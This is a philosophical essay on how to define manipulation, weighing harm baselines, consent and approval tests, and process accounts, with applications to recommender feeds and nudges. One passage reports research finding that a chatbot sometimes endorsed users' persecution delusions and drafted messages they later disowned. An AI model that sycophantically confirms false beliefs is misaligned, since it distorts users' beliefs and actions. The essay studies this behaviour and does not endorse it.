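The third difficulty affects the one case that the counterfactual baseline repaired. Suppose the seller hides the recall notice from the uninformed buyer, and his manager would have shredded it if he hadn't. Because of the manager, she would have known nothing about the recall even without the seller's interference. The seller therefore left her beliefs as they would have been, so by the definition he didn't manipulate her. The manager didn't either, because he did nothing. The definition implies that nobody manipulated her, even though she bought a dangerous car because the seller hid the notice.

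### Worse off than before, or than otherwise

Philosophers call this problem *preemption* and have discussed it mostly in connection with harm, where they face the same choice of baseline. Most follow the *counterfactual comparative account*. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) formulates it as the view that an event is harmful overall if the person would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen, meaning the imagined situation that differs least from the real one.

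The rival view compares people with how they were before. Zhou (2024) argues in *What it means for an event to harm* that an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. Unlike the claim that every significant change is harm, this view counts only changes for the worse, so it doesn't imply that losing a phobia harmed the therapy patient.

The two views differ on a thief who intercepts a cheque that a woman didn't know was coming. He doesn't seem to have made her worse off than before, since she is no poorer than she was yesterday. But she is poorer than she would have been, and most people would say he harmed her. Cases of preemption support Zhou's view. If one thief takes a man's golf clubs a moment before another would have, the man is no worse off than he would have been, but the first thief has made him worse off than he was.

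Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula, so that an AI system could take harm into account when making decisions. In its simplest form, with a list of possible outcomes, the harm of an action is:

h = Σ P(y* would have happened | what did happen) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is an outcome that might have followed if the agent had taken a *default action* instead. U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over every possible y*, and the "max" means that only outcomes better than the actual one count. A matching formula for benefit counts only the outcomes that are worse.

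Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive on either treatment. With Treatment 1, 60 are cured and half of the other 40 recover by themselves. If the default is no treatment, the harm of Treatment 1 is 0, because the patients who die would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered without it, so its harm is 10 in 100, or 0.1.

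The second treatment also saves more people who would otherwise have died, 40 compared with 30. Both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3, which equals benefit minus harm. A system that scores treatments only by survival will therefore rate them equally. Richens and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm by a number λ, set higher the more we want the system to avoid harm, and subtracting the result from the survival rate. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

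A trial that only counted survivors could not tell these treatments apart, because calculating the harm requires knowing how each treatment works. Experiments on persuasion have the same limitation. Two chatbots might leave the same number of people believing a falsehood, even if one changed nobody's mind and the other corrected some people and misled an equal number of others.

Someone also has to choose the default action used in the formula. Path-specific objectives, a way of training AI systems to disregard some of their effects, require the same choice. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is just an acquaintance, the obvious default is that she keeps them, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him. The physical events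 could be the same in both cases, but the defaults differ because Bob was owed the clubs only in the second.

Suppose a seller hides a car's recall from a buyer, and a stranger at the garage also knows about it but says nothing. The buyer would have been better informed had the stranger spoken up, yet few people would call him a manipulator. The seller is different, partly because he actively kept the news from her and partly because she could expect him to pass it on. A counterfactual definition can reflect this by setting a different baseline for each man, but the baseline then depends on a view about what each of them ought to have done.

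Even with an agreed default, there may be no fact about how things would have gone. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard way of reasoning about what would have happened makes the value of any event indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. To avoid this, we would need a theory of statements about what would have happened that lets us ignore freak possibilities. Adam Wingårdh goes further in a paper described in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He thinks that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that he would not.

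Using probabilities reduces this worry. Richens and colleagues' formula averages over the ways things might have gone, and Carroll and colleagues average over many simulated runs. An average may be enough for a company choosing between two recommenders. It is less satisfying for a viewer who wants to know whether the feed changed her, because a year of her life without it could have gone in countless ways. The most anyone can tell her may be that she would probably have liked football somewhat less.

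### When someone else would have done it anyway

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the standard account goes wrong about preemption because its test for causes is too simple. The test is whether the outcome would have been different without the event. They use an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so by this test the heart attack made no difference and did him no harm.

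Their own test allows us to hold some facts as they really were while we imagine the event away. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the person ends up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard for the case;
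- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The same reasoning would apply to the uninformed buyer. The manager did not in fact shred anything. If we hold that fixed and imagine that the seller passed the notice on, the buyer learns about the recall. The seller's act therefore caused her ignorance, even though she would have been ignorant anyway. So a definition of manipulation could require the influence to *cause* a significant difference in someone's beliefs or preferences, and use this more permissive test for causation.

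The default utility serves much the same purpose as Richens and colleagues' default action and is just as open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. They think it reasonable to say that he harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but that he merely failed to benefit the waiter in European countries where nobody expects a tip. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows where people who disagree about harm differ.

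They also object to using default actions at all. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing that medicine is the default, the doctor's action matches the default, so under the formula it caused no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking what the medicine did to the patient should use "no treatment" as the default. That gives the right answer in this case, but it means choosing the default to suit the question.

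Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently, by counting only the harm that travels along a chosen causal route. When Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have, they leave out Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this method doesn't explain how to choose the routes. Richens and colleagues respond that the more permissive test of causation finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't try, so the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier.

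The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sharpshooter did not actually fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Under Beckers and colleagues' test, the officer's decision to stay was therefore a cause of the death and harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues find this hard to believe, and they seem right. Yet the case has much the same structure as that of the seller and his manager, where holding a fact fixed gave the answer we wanted. The obvious difference is that the seller hid the notice himself, while the officer only stood by as someone else fired.

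Another pair of cases fits a single causal model, yet people judge the harm differently. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent Eve, a better thief, from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies quickly. Both times Alice leaves Bob worse off than he was but better off than he would have been if she had done nothing. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him, but Richens and colleagues report the intuition that she didn't harm him by shooting him. To get both answers, they count Alice's effect on Eve in the shooting, because she shot Bob only to spare him from Eve, and leave it out in the theft.

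Manipulators with different motives can have similar effects on their targets. For example, one man frightens his brother away from a cult with invented stories about its leader. Another man does the same to a stranger, but in order to recruit him into his own, slightly less harmful cult. Each target believes something false and ends up better off than he would have been without the influence. People are likely to judge the two men very differently, but comparing outcomes gives them no reason to.

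### Manipulation that does no harm, and harm without manipulation

Even if we settled all of this and could say exactly when one person has harmed another, we would still not have a definition of manipulation, because harm and manipulation can each occur without the other.

The faulty part may never fail, and the uninformed buyer may enjoy the car for five years and then sell it for a good price. She would then be no worse off than with a safe car, and perhaps better off than if she had gone on looking. She did run a risk, which some people would count as a harm in itself. But the seller still manipulated her on the day of the sale, however well the car performed afterwards.

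Manipulation can even benefit the target, and the manipulator may intend it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up careers to her and makes her better at thinking critically about herself, so it arguably gives her more control over her own life. The guilt-tripped friend might likewise have a wonderful evening and pass her exam anyway. She could be glad she went and still resent how her friend got her to go.

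According to the encyclopedia, most people find it implausible that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target, and hardly any philosopher defends that view. If it were true, there would be nothing to say against the teacher. Arguments about "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, also count against it, since critics who call a nudge manipulative don't withdraw the charge when they hear that it made people healthier. Harm still matters, because a manipulator who also ruins his victim does something worse than one who doesn't.

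Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, also consider nudges as possible cases of beneficial manipulation. They mention organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people are donors unless they opt out, because changing a default takes effort. This is a weaker example than the teacher because it mostly benefits patients waiting for an organ, rather than the person who didn't opt out.

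Conversely, plenty of harm involves no manipulation. The aspiring runner may follow his coach's honest and sensible plan and tear a tendon in the third week. He is worse off than before and worse off than he would have been without the coach, so the training harmed him on either account. If the news reader had worked for the minister's campaign, learning the truth about him could lead her to lose a job and several friends. She would arguably be worse off for having read the paper, but the paper wouldn't have manipulated her.

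As Carroll and colleagues note, one could argue that even beneficial manipulation is often harmful, because it overrides a person's autonomy or her ability to reason for herself. On this view, the teacher harmed the student a little while benefiting her a great deal, and all manipulation might turn out to be harmful in at least one respect. But comparing the student's life with the one she would otherwise have led wouldn't reveal this kind of harm, because the comparison shows only a better career and a sharper mind. We would have to look at how the teacher got her into the class, and whether she would have accepted being influenced in that way.

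## The person's own approval of the change

The most direct way to find out whether someone accepts an influence is to ask her. A natural proposal is that a change in what she believes or wants is legitimate if she approves of it and manipulative if she doesn't. This could separate the aspiring runner from the steered viewer even if their tastes changed by the same amount, and it needs no outside theory of what is good for either of them. But people can approve of a change before it happens or after, and they can like where it leaves them while objecting to how it came about. That gives at least four tests:

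- *Consent to the result*: before the influence begins, she agrees to end up with the new belief or preference.
- *Consent to the means*: before the influence begins, she agrees to the method.
- *Approval afterwards*: once she has changed, she is glad of it.
- *Informed reflection*: she learns how the change came about, thinks it over with a clear head, and doesn't reject it.

The last of these comes from the philosopher John Christman's historical account of autonomy. In 1991 he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her ability to reflect must be unimpaired, so failing to resist because of hypnosis doesn't count. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the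 desire once she considered its history. On either version, two people can have the same desire while only one of them holds it autonomously.

| Test | Aspiring runner | Therapy patient | Steered viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consent to the means | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Informed reflection | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

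The runner's case passes every test as long as the coach does what they agreed. Suppose the coach instead slips a stimulant into the runner's water before each run, so that the runner comes to associate running with feeling wonderful. The runner still gets the result he asked for, and he will be grateful if he never finds out. Only the tests that cover the coach's method would count against the coach.

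A patient with a fear of dogs agrees to gradual exposure after the therapist explains it. In the third week, a few feet from a spaniel, he begs to stop. What he agreed to now conflicts with what he wants, and the idea of consent doesn't settle which should count. A decent therapist would probably slow down, which suggests that consent to a method has to last as long as the method is in use.

The viewer never agreed to become a football fan. She ticked a box accepting personalised recommendations, which meant agreeing to let the app learn her tastes, not change them. She now enjoys the clips. If someone told her that the feed had moved her towards football because that was the easiest way to keep her watching, she might be angry, or she might say that she likes football now. Either reaction seems sensible, and people disagree about her case.

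Consenting in advance to a particular change in belief makes little sense, because someone who expected to lose trust in the minister would already trust him less. But the news reader could agree to read a newspaper that checks its facts.

Informed reflection can also handle the two cases in which nothing changed, if people may reflect on beliefs they kept and on things they did. The uninformed buyer would be furious to learn why she still thought the car was safe. The guilt-tripped friend already knows how her friend got her to the party, and may well resent it. The test therefore matches ordinary judgement in about five of the six cases, though the viewer's case is in doubt. The starting-state baseline matches it in one case and the counterfactual baseline in two.

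This definition scores much better, but partly because it relies on the buyer's own sense of what counts as manipulation. She uses that sense when she reflects on what the seller did, and she objects because he hid the notice. An engineer who wants to know which influences to avoid learns little from being told that manipulation is whatever people would object to on reflection.

### Preferences about preferences

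Franklin and colleagues use separate terms for approving of a result and approving of a method. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences one has, such as the runner's wish to like running, or the wish of someone with racist or sexist instincts to be rid of them. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences form. For example, the runner might want to like running but not want a stimulant in his water.

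Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to want influences that serve their interests, help with their goals and aren't manipulative. That is sensible advice, but it can't define manipulation because it already uses the word.

A companion paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), applies these ideas to recommendation feeds. It sorts people's likes and dislikes by whether the person is happy to have them. A film someone enjoys but wishes she didn't is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about himself, has a "guilty hatred", as the runner did at first. People also have wishes about their future tastes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cooking.

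Ashton and Franklin criticise methods that compare users with how they would have been without the system, or that penalise "unnatural" shifts. Some users welcome a shift that the recommender caused, like the viewer who asked the app to help her get into football. Tracing causes will show only that the feed changed both her and the steered viewer. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system can separate welcome changes from manipulative ones only by learning what its users want to want.

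The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to tell good changes from bad by their causes alone. It may still be possible to prevent manipulation without knowing people's meta-preferences. For example, a company could show every post in order of publication, which would remove most of its power to steer people. But such a feed wouldn't help someone who wanted to learn to like mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin would count that as a failure too, since it could trap people in tastes they want to lose.

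They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn audiences about content. This might work for a single disturbing film. But one football clip changes almost nothing, so the viewer would approve each clip and never get to approve or reject the change that builds up over a year. They also suggest telling users what the system has inferred about their tastes, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could reply that she isn't a fan. This would at least let the viewer see the overall drift.

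In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recommender can serve people's wishes about their own reading. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and used the answers to train two kinds of model. Next, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation, based on their predicted actual preference, based on their predicted ideal preference, or chosen at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed.

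People were more likely to choose an article matched to what they actually wanted (52 per cent) than one matched to what they ideally wanted (40 per cent), and they enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But those who read the ideal article felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87), and they were willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service. A company that looked only at clicks would therefore pick the recommender its users valued less.

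The benefit was modest, since even the ideal articles scored just below the middle of the scale for making people better off. Participants had also given similar ratings before reading anything, with 4.06 for the ideal recommendation and 3.37 for the actual one, so they may have been reporting an existing opinion that personal finance tips are good for you and celebrity scandals aren't. Each person read only one article, so the experiment can't show how such a feed would affect people's tastes over a year, or whether their ideals would stay the same.

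### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments face a similar question when they use nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, wrote in 2008 that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase doesn't specify when choosers should make this judgment. The economist Robert Sugden criticised it on other grounds, and Sunstein set out Sugden's objections and replied to them in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017).

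Sugden saw two ways to read the standard. It could apply to people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and welcomes gruesome pictures on the packet. Sugden accepted such cases but thought they were few. Or the standard could appeal to *latent preferences*, which a person supposedly has beneath her mistakes. This second reading assumes that people have stable, rational preferences that their errors hide, and Sugden found no good psychological basis for that assumption. Even people who make no mistakes may choose differently when a cafeteria moves the salad to the front. If they have no fixed preference, the planner is deciding what is good for them.

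Sunstein replied that he and Thaler had never denied being paternalists. They meant the standard to limit what paternalists may do. Satnav guidance is paternalistic about the route, but the driver chooses the destination, and he thinks many nudges resemble it. Automatic enrolment in a pension, for example, helps an employee who meant to sign up but never got round to it.

He also disputed that self-control problems are rare. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any such problem, and 70 per cent said they did. But he began the question by telling them that many people believe they have one, which resembles the messages about other people's behaviour that he lists as nudges. He also asked about self-control in general, and someone can admit to eating too much cake without wanting the government to rearrange the cafeteria so that they eat less.

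Sunstein concedes more about a third group, people whose preferences come from the nudge itself. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is happy with it. She would also have been happy with an expensive plan with better cover, if her employer had chosen that instead. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't determine which plan is better, because she will judge herself better off with whichever one she gets. Planners would have to investigate which one was better for her, or find out what well-informed people choose when there is no default. The standard still rules out a plan that she would dislike afterwards, but this is a weak limit on anyone who is good at changing what people like. Sunstein himself recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother after being tortured.

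### Approval that the influence produced

A manipulator who thoroughly changes what his victim wants also changes what she will say about the change. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a version of this worry that involves a nudge rather than torture. A man prefers life without children. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is now delighted that it did. His approval is sincere and may even be correct, but it exists only because of the nudge. Paul and Sunstein had raised this as a problem for judging nudges by what people think afterwards.

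The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown that expecting to be glad of a choice later can be a poor reason to make it, even when nobody else is involved. In Pettigrew's telling, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, because she will love that child and won't wish for a different one. But she plainly ought to wait.

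Evidence from real conversations suggests that people can approve of a change even when their view of the world is distorted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A change in her views doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which is present, for example, when the chatbot confirms a delusion or the user hands over her moral judgements to it.

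A version of Claude rated the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because the scale has only four levels. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree too readily with what users already suspected. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

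Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Where the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

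Each rating came from the conversation it concerned, and nobody asked the same users again later. The low ratings are also partly a product of the method, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by the regret users expressed. The result about false beliefs is more informative. Most users who came to believe conspiracy theories in these conversations, and seemed to act on them, expressed continued belief and no regret. People who still hold a false belief see no reason to object to how they acquired it, so their later approval is least reliable when the distortion has been most effective.

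These users willingly asked Claude what to do, whether they were right, and what to write, and Anthropic says they were not passively manipulated. If that is correct, a person can consent to the means of influence, get what she asked for, and later regret it without anyone having manipulated her. This counts against treating every change a person later rejects as manipulation.

Approval also matters because companies use it to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would favour and steers training towards them. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the reply the model scored highest, out of up to 32, barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So this model provided little protection against disempowerment, though it also did not push towards it, as the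 thumbs-up data might have suggested it would.

### Asking earlier, asking someone else, or asking about the means

One reply to the problem of manufactured approval is to require that the person approve both before and after the change. This protects the man who didn't want children and rules out the feed, which the viewer would have rejected at the start. But the cult recruit who longs for the devotion he sees in others approves before and after, and the cult may have manipulated him throughout.

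Pettigrew gives a different kind of counterexample. A woman values a childless life at 120 and life as a parent at 128. If she becomes a parent, her outlook will darken, and she will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test, even though she would go from a life she values at 120 to one she values at 12.

Pettigrew therefore asks people to judge by the weighted average of their earlier and later values that he defends in his book. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores 99 for this woman and childlessness 120, so the nudge fails the test. But an influencer who can't get someone's approval beforehand can still pass by making them love the result intensely. Pettigrew's reluctant adopter values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 beforehand, and will value parenthood at 128 afterwards.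 Parenthood then averages 38, so the government may nudge him after all. Any later value above 24 would have been enough. Pettigrew does allow people to give a future self less weight if they don't recognise themselves in it, and none if they find its values abhorrent.

Another reply is to ask someone the influence hasn't affected whether they approve of the change. For the steered viewer, this could be the person she would have been without the app, fully informed about what it did. She would presumably object, while an untreated patient and an untrained runner would approve of their treatment and training, so this test agrees with ordinary judgement in all three cases. It works less well for experiences like eating durian, which people can't judge until they have had them. It also shares the flaws of the counterfactual baseline. Without her teacher's encouragement, the girl whose family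 kept her from studying medicine might see no point in it. We could ask a sensible outsider instead, but then the judgement would no longer be the person's own.

The most promising reply is to ask whether the person approves of the means. Pettigrew points out that someone may be glad of her choice but not glad that somebody nudged her into it, because she wants to direct her own life, even if she makes mistakes. People can also say, before any particular person tries to influence them, that they don't want sellers to hide safety notices from them or coaches to drug them. A manipulator would find it harder to shape these general wishes to suit his purposes than to shape someone's approval of the result.

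But people sometimes object to honest methods. The man who spent years on a conspiracy forum may have told his sister that he never wants to discuss it. If she sits him down with the documents anyway, she overrides a clear preference about how his beliefs should change. This may be rude, but few people would call it manipulation. People can also welcome methods that would normally count as manipulative. A student might ask her flatmate to make her feel guilty whenever she skips revision. Her request seems to make the guilt trips acceptable, but it is harder to say whether they are still manipulation.

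### Where the meta-preferences came from

All of these tests rely on an attitude of the person that the influencer could have shaped. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender required to respect people's meta-preferences might try to change those instead, and they don't know how easy this would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences a better standard from week to week, but it also means that an advertiser who manages to instil one will profit from it for longer.

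If an advertiser planted the runner's wish to like running, we might ask whether the runner approves of having that wish. But his approval is a third-order preference, and somebody could have planted that too. Moving up another level doesn't help, because any further attitude could also have been planted.

One way to stop the regress is to ask only whether *this* influencer shaped the standard we judge him by. The coach didn't create the runner's wish, so by this test he didn't manipulate the runner, whatever the advertiser did. The test is workable and roughly matches how people assign blame in everyday life. But, like the starting-state baseline, it favours whoever influenced the person first. Someone who grew up in a cult could approve, by standards the cult gave her, of everything a new and equally manipulative leader did to her.

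Christman's account stops the regress by requiring only that a person be able to examine how she came by a desire and reject it if she finds something wrong. She doesn't have to have chosen her own standards from nothing, which would be impossible. The cult member fails this test if her teachers trained her to treat every doubt as a sin, because she then can't examine her upbringing properly. A woman whose equally strict parents let her argue with them might pass, even if she ends up with the same faith.

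People disagree, however, about what counts as a clear head. Many theorists defer to the preferences someone would have with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that favouring these conditions is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their truest preferences emerge when they are emotional. Pettigrew finds the same difficulty in a pension nudge. An employee pays £140 a month into her pension and cares too little about her distant future to raise it to £200. Whether she would approve of a nudge towards £200 if she were fully rational depends on whether caring so little about the future is irrational, and experts disagree about that.

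The cult member's case seems much clearer than the pension saver's. Training someone to fear her own doubts damages her ability to reflect, whatever she later says about it, while a careful argument leaves that ability intact even if it upsets her. We have to distinguish the two by how the influence works on her, rather than by whether she approves of it.

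## Defining manipulation by how the influence works

Most philosophers who define manipulation do so by what an influence does to someone's thinking, regardless of how large the change is or whether she is glad of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these *process accounts* describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Philosophie.ch lists that entry among Robert Noggle's publications. He has defended a trickery account since 1996, so the survey comes from a party to the dispute, though it includes objections to his view.

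### Getting around reason

Because manipulation differs from rational persuasion, it seems natural to say that it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. The best example is subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message that nobody consciously sees makes an audience want a certain drink. Hypnosis would also count, and so would appeals to motives that the target doesn't know she has, which the philosopher Eric Cave calls "motive manipulation". (In reality, hypnosis and subliminal messages are probably much weaker than this.)

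Literal bypassing is too rare to define manipulation. A definition based on it would exclude all ten of Irving's tactics, because Tonya deliberates in every case. Such a definition could also include the phobia treatment, which involves little argument.

A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp define psychological manipulation as influencing someone through mental processes other than those involved in understanding. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects that this would include asking someone on a date in a cute, flirtatious way. Moral argument often relies on feeling too. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule, for example, asks you to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end.

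A defender could reply that emotions are often a sensible response to the facts, so an appeal to emotion can be an appeal to reason. That seems right, but the defender then has to specify which emotional appeals are reasonable, which is nearly the original problem of specifying which ones are manipulative.

Manipulation may also work through good reasoning. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk builds on the philosopher Moti Gorin's work and imagines a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because the voters care about it. Klenk thinks she manipulates them. Others might call her merely insincere, since the voters heard the same arguments a sincere candidate would have given.

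### Influence that people don't notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. On their definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator influences people in a way they "aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of".

This definition fits many familiar tricks. Barnhill uses the political theorist Robert Goodin's example of renaming the American War Department the Department of Defense. The new name presupposes that somebody is threatening the country, and people may accept this without considering it. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since they can't examine an influence they haven't noticed.

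But plenty of manipulation is obvious to its target. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father wants her to save the money, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels, even though she may understand what he is doing.

One response is to require only that the manipulator's *intention* be hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. This is true of Shakespeare's Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while persuading him that his wife is unfaithful, but not of a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny the intention, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on that either.

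Susser and his co-authors instead classify open influence as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or as coercion, as Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. This is consistent, but it fits the guilt-tripped friend poorly. Coercion is a poor fit because the student could have stayed at home and put up with the sulking, while Cody left Valerie no sensible alternative to handing over her money. Calling the sulking persuasion also stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning.

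Hidden influence isn't always manipulative, either. Barnhill compares a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window with a homeowner who bakes cookies so that prospective buyers will like the smell of her house. She counts only the homeowner as a manipulator. Passers-by and prospective buyers may be equally unaware of the smell's effect on them, but a delicious smell is a good reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house.

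### Falling short of ideals

That difference is central to the account Noggle published in 1996. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to whatever matters most. In Noggle's view, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move another person's levers away from the settings he believes are ideal for her.

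Even an entirely non-rational method need not be manipulative. If a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what he has reason to do, Noggle calls it therapy. The therapy patient and the aspiring runner are therefore not problems for the account. It also explains why making someone feel guilty is sometimes acceptable. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has embezzled money, and her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. He makes her feel guilty again, but this time he thinks the guilt is appropriate.

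Barnhill considers this account almost right and amends it case by case. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her more agreeable, her thinking would fall short of several ideals, but Barnhill says drugging someone isn't manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to be "direct", a word she admits is imprecise. By this standard, the coach who slipped a stimulant into the runner's water certainly did something wrong, but he didn't manipulate the runner. Barnhill also excludes simple intimidation and lying, which Noggle counts as manipulation. She concedes that these exclusions may look ad hoc.

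Barnhill's main amendment concerns self-interest. Suppose an adviser tells a president that invading another country would help him win re-election, and the president invades for that reason. The president's emotions and motives are disgracefully selfish and fall short of any decent ideal, and the adviser knows it. Yet Barnhill thinks the adviser simply gave him information and advice rather than manipulating him.

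Barnhill argues that manipulation can lead people to act in their own interests. In her example, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The medicine is good for him, but the nurse has still manipulated him. She suggests that the test is whether this *kind* of shortfall usually serves people's interests. Doing things to please someone who flirts with you usually doesn't, unlike selfishness.

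A final case complicates this. An adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent stirs up the president's competitive spite, knowing that voters will see it and dislike him. Such spite may usually help a politician, but here it will hurt him. Barnhill's full definition of manipulation is therefore intentionally and directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the manipulator's ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context.

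Barnhill admits this definition is cumbersome. She suggests a more intuitive version, in which manipulation means making someone give in to a weakness, even one that is a weakness only in those circumstances. This fits flattery and guilt trips well. It is less clear what weakness the uninformed buyer gave in to, though trusting a car seller might count as one.

### Pressure short of coercion

Klenk objects that some manipulators don't need their targets to fall short of any standard. For example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. Her belief that he means it may be correct and her worry reasonable, but she eats because he pressures her.

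Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this kind in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she should take it, but she agrees because she feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be difficult, though not overwhelmingly so. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such cases manipulation and place them between persuasion and coercion. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, influence becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

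The pressure account covers guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which the hidden-influence account misses. It doesn't cover the case of the uninformed buyer, since the seller put no pressure on her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though, most writers who link manipulation to pressure claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure.

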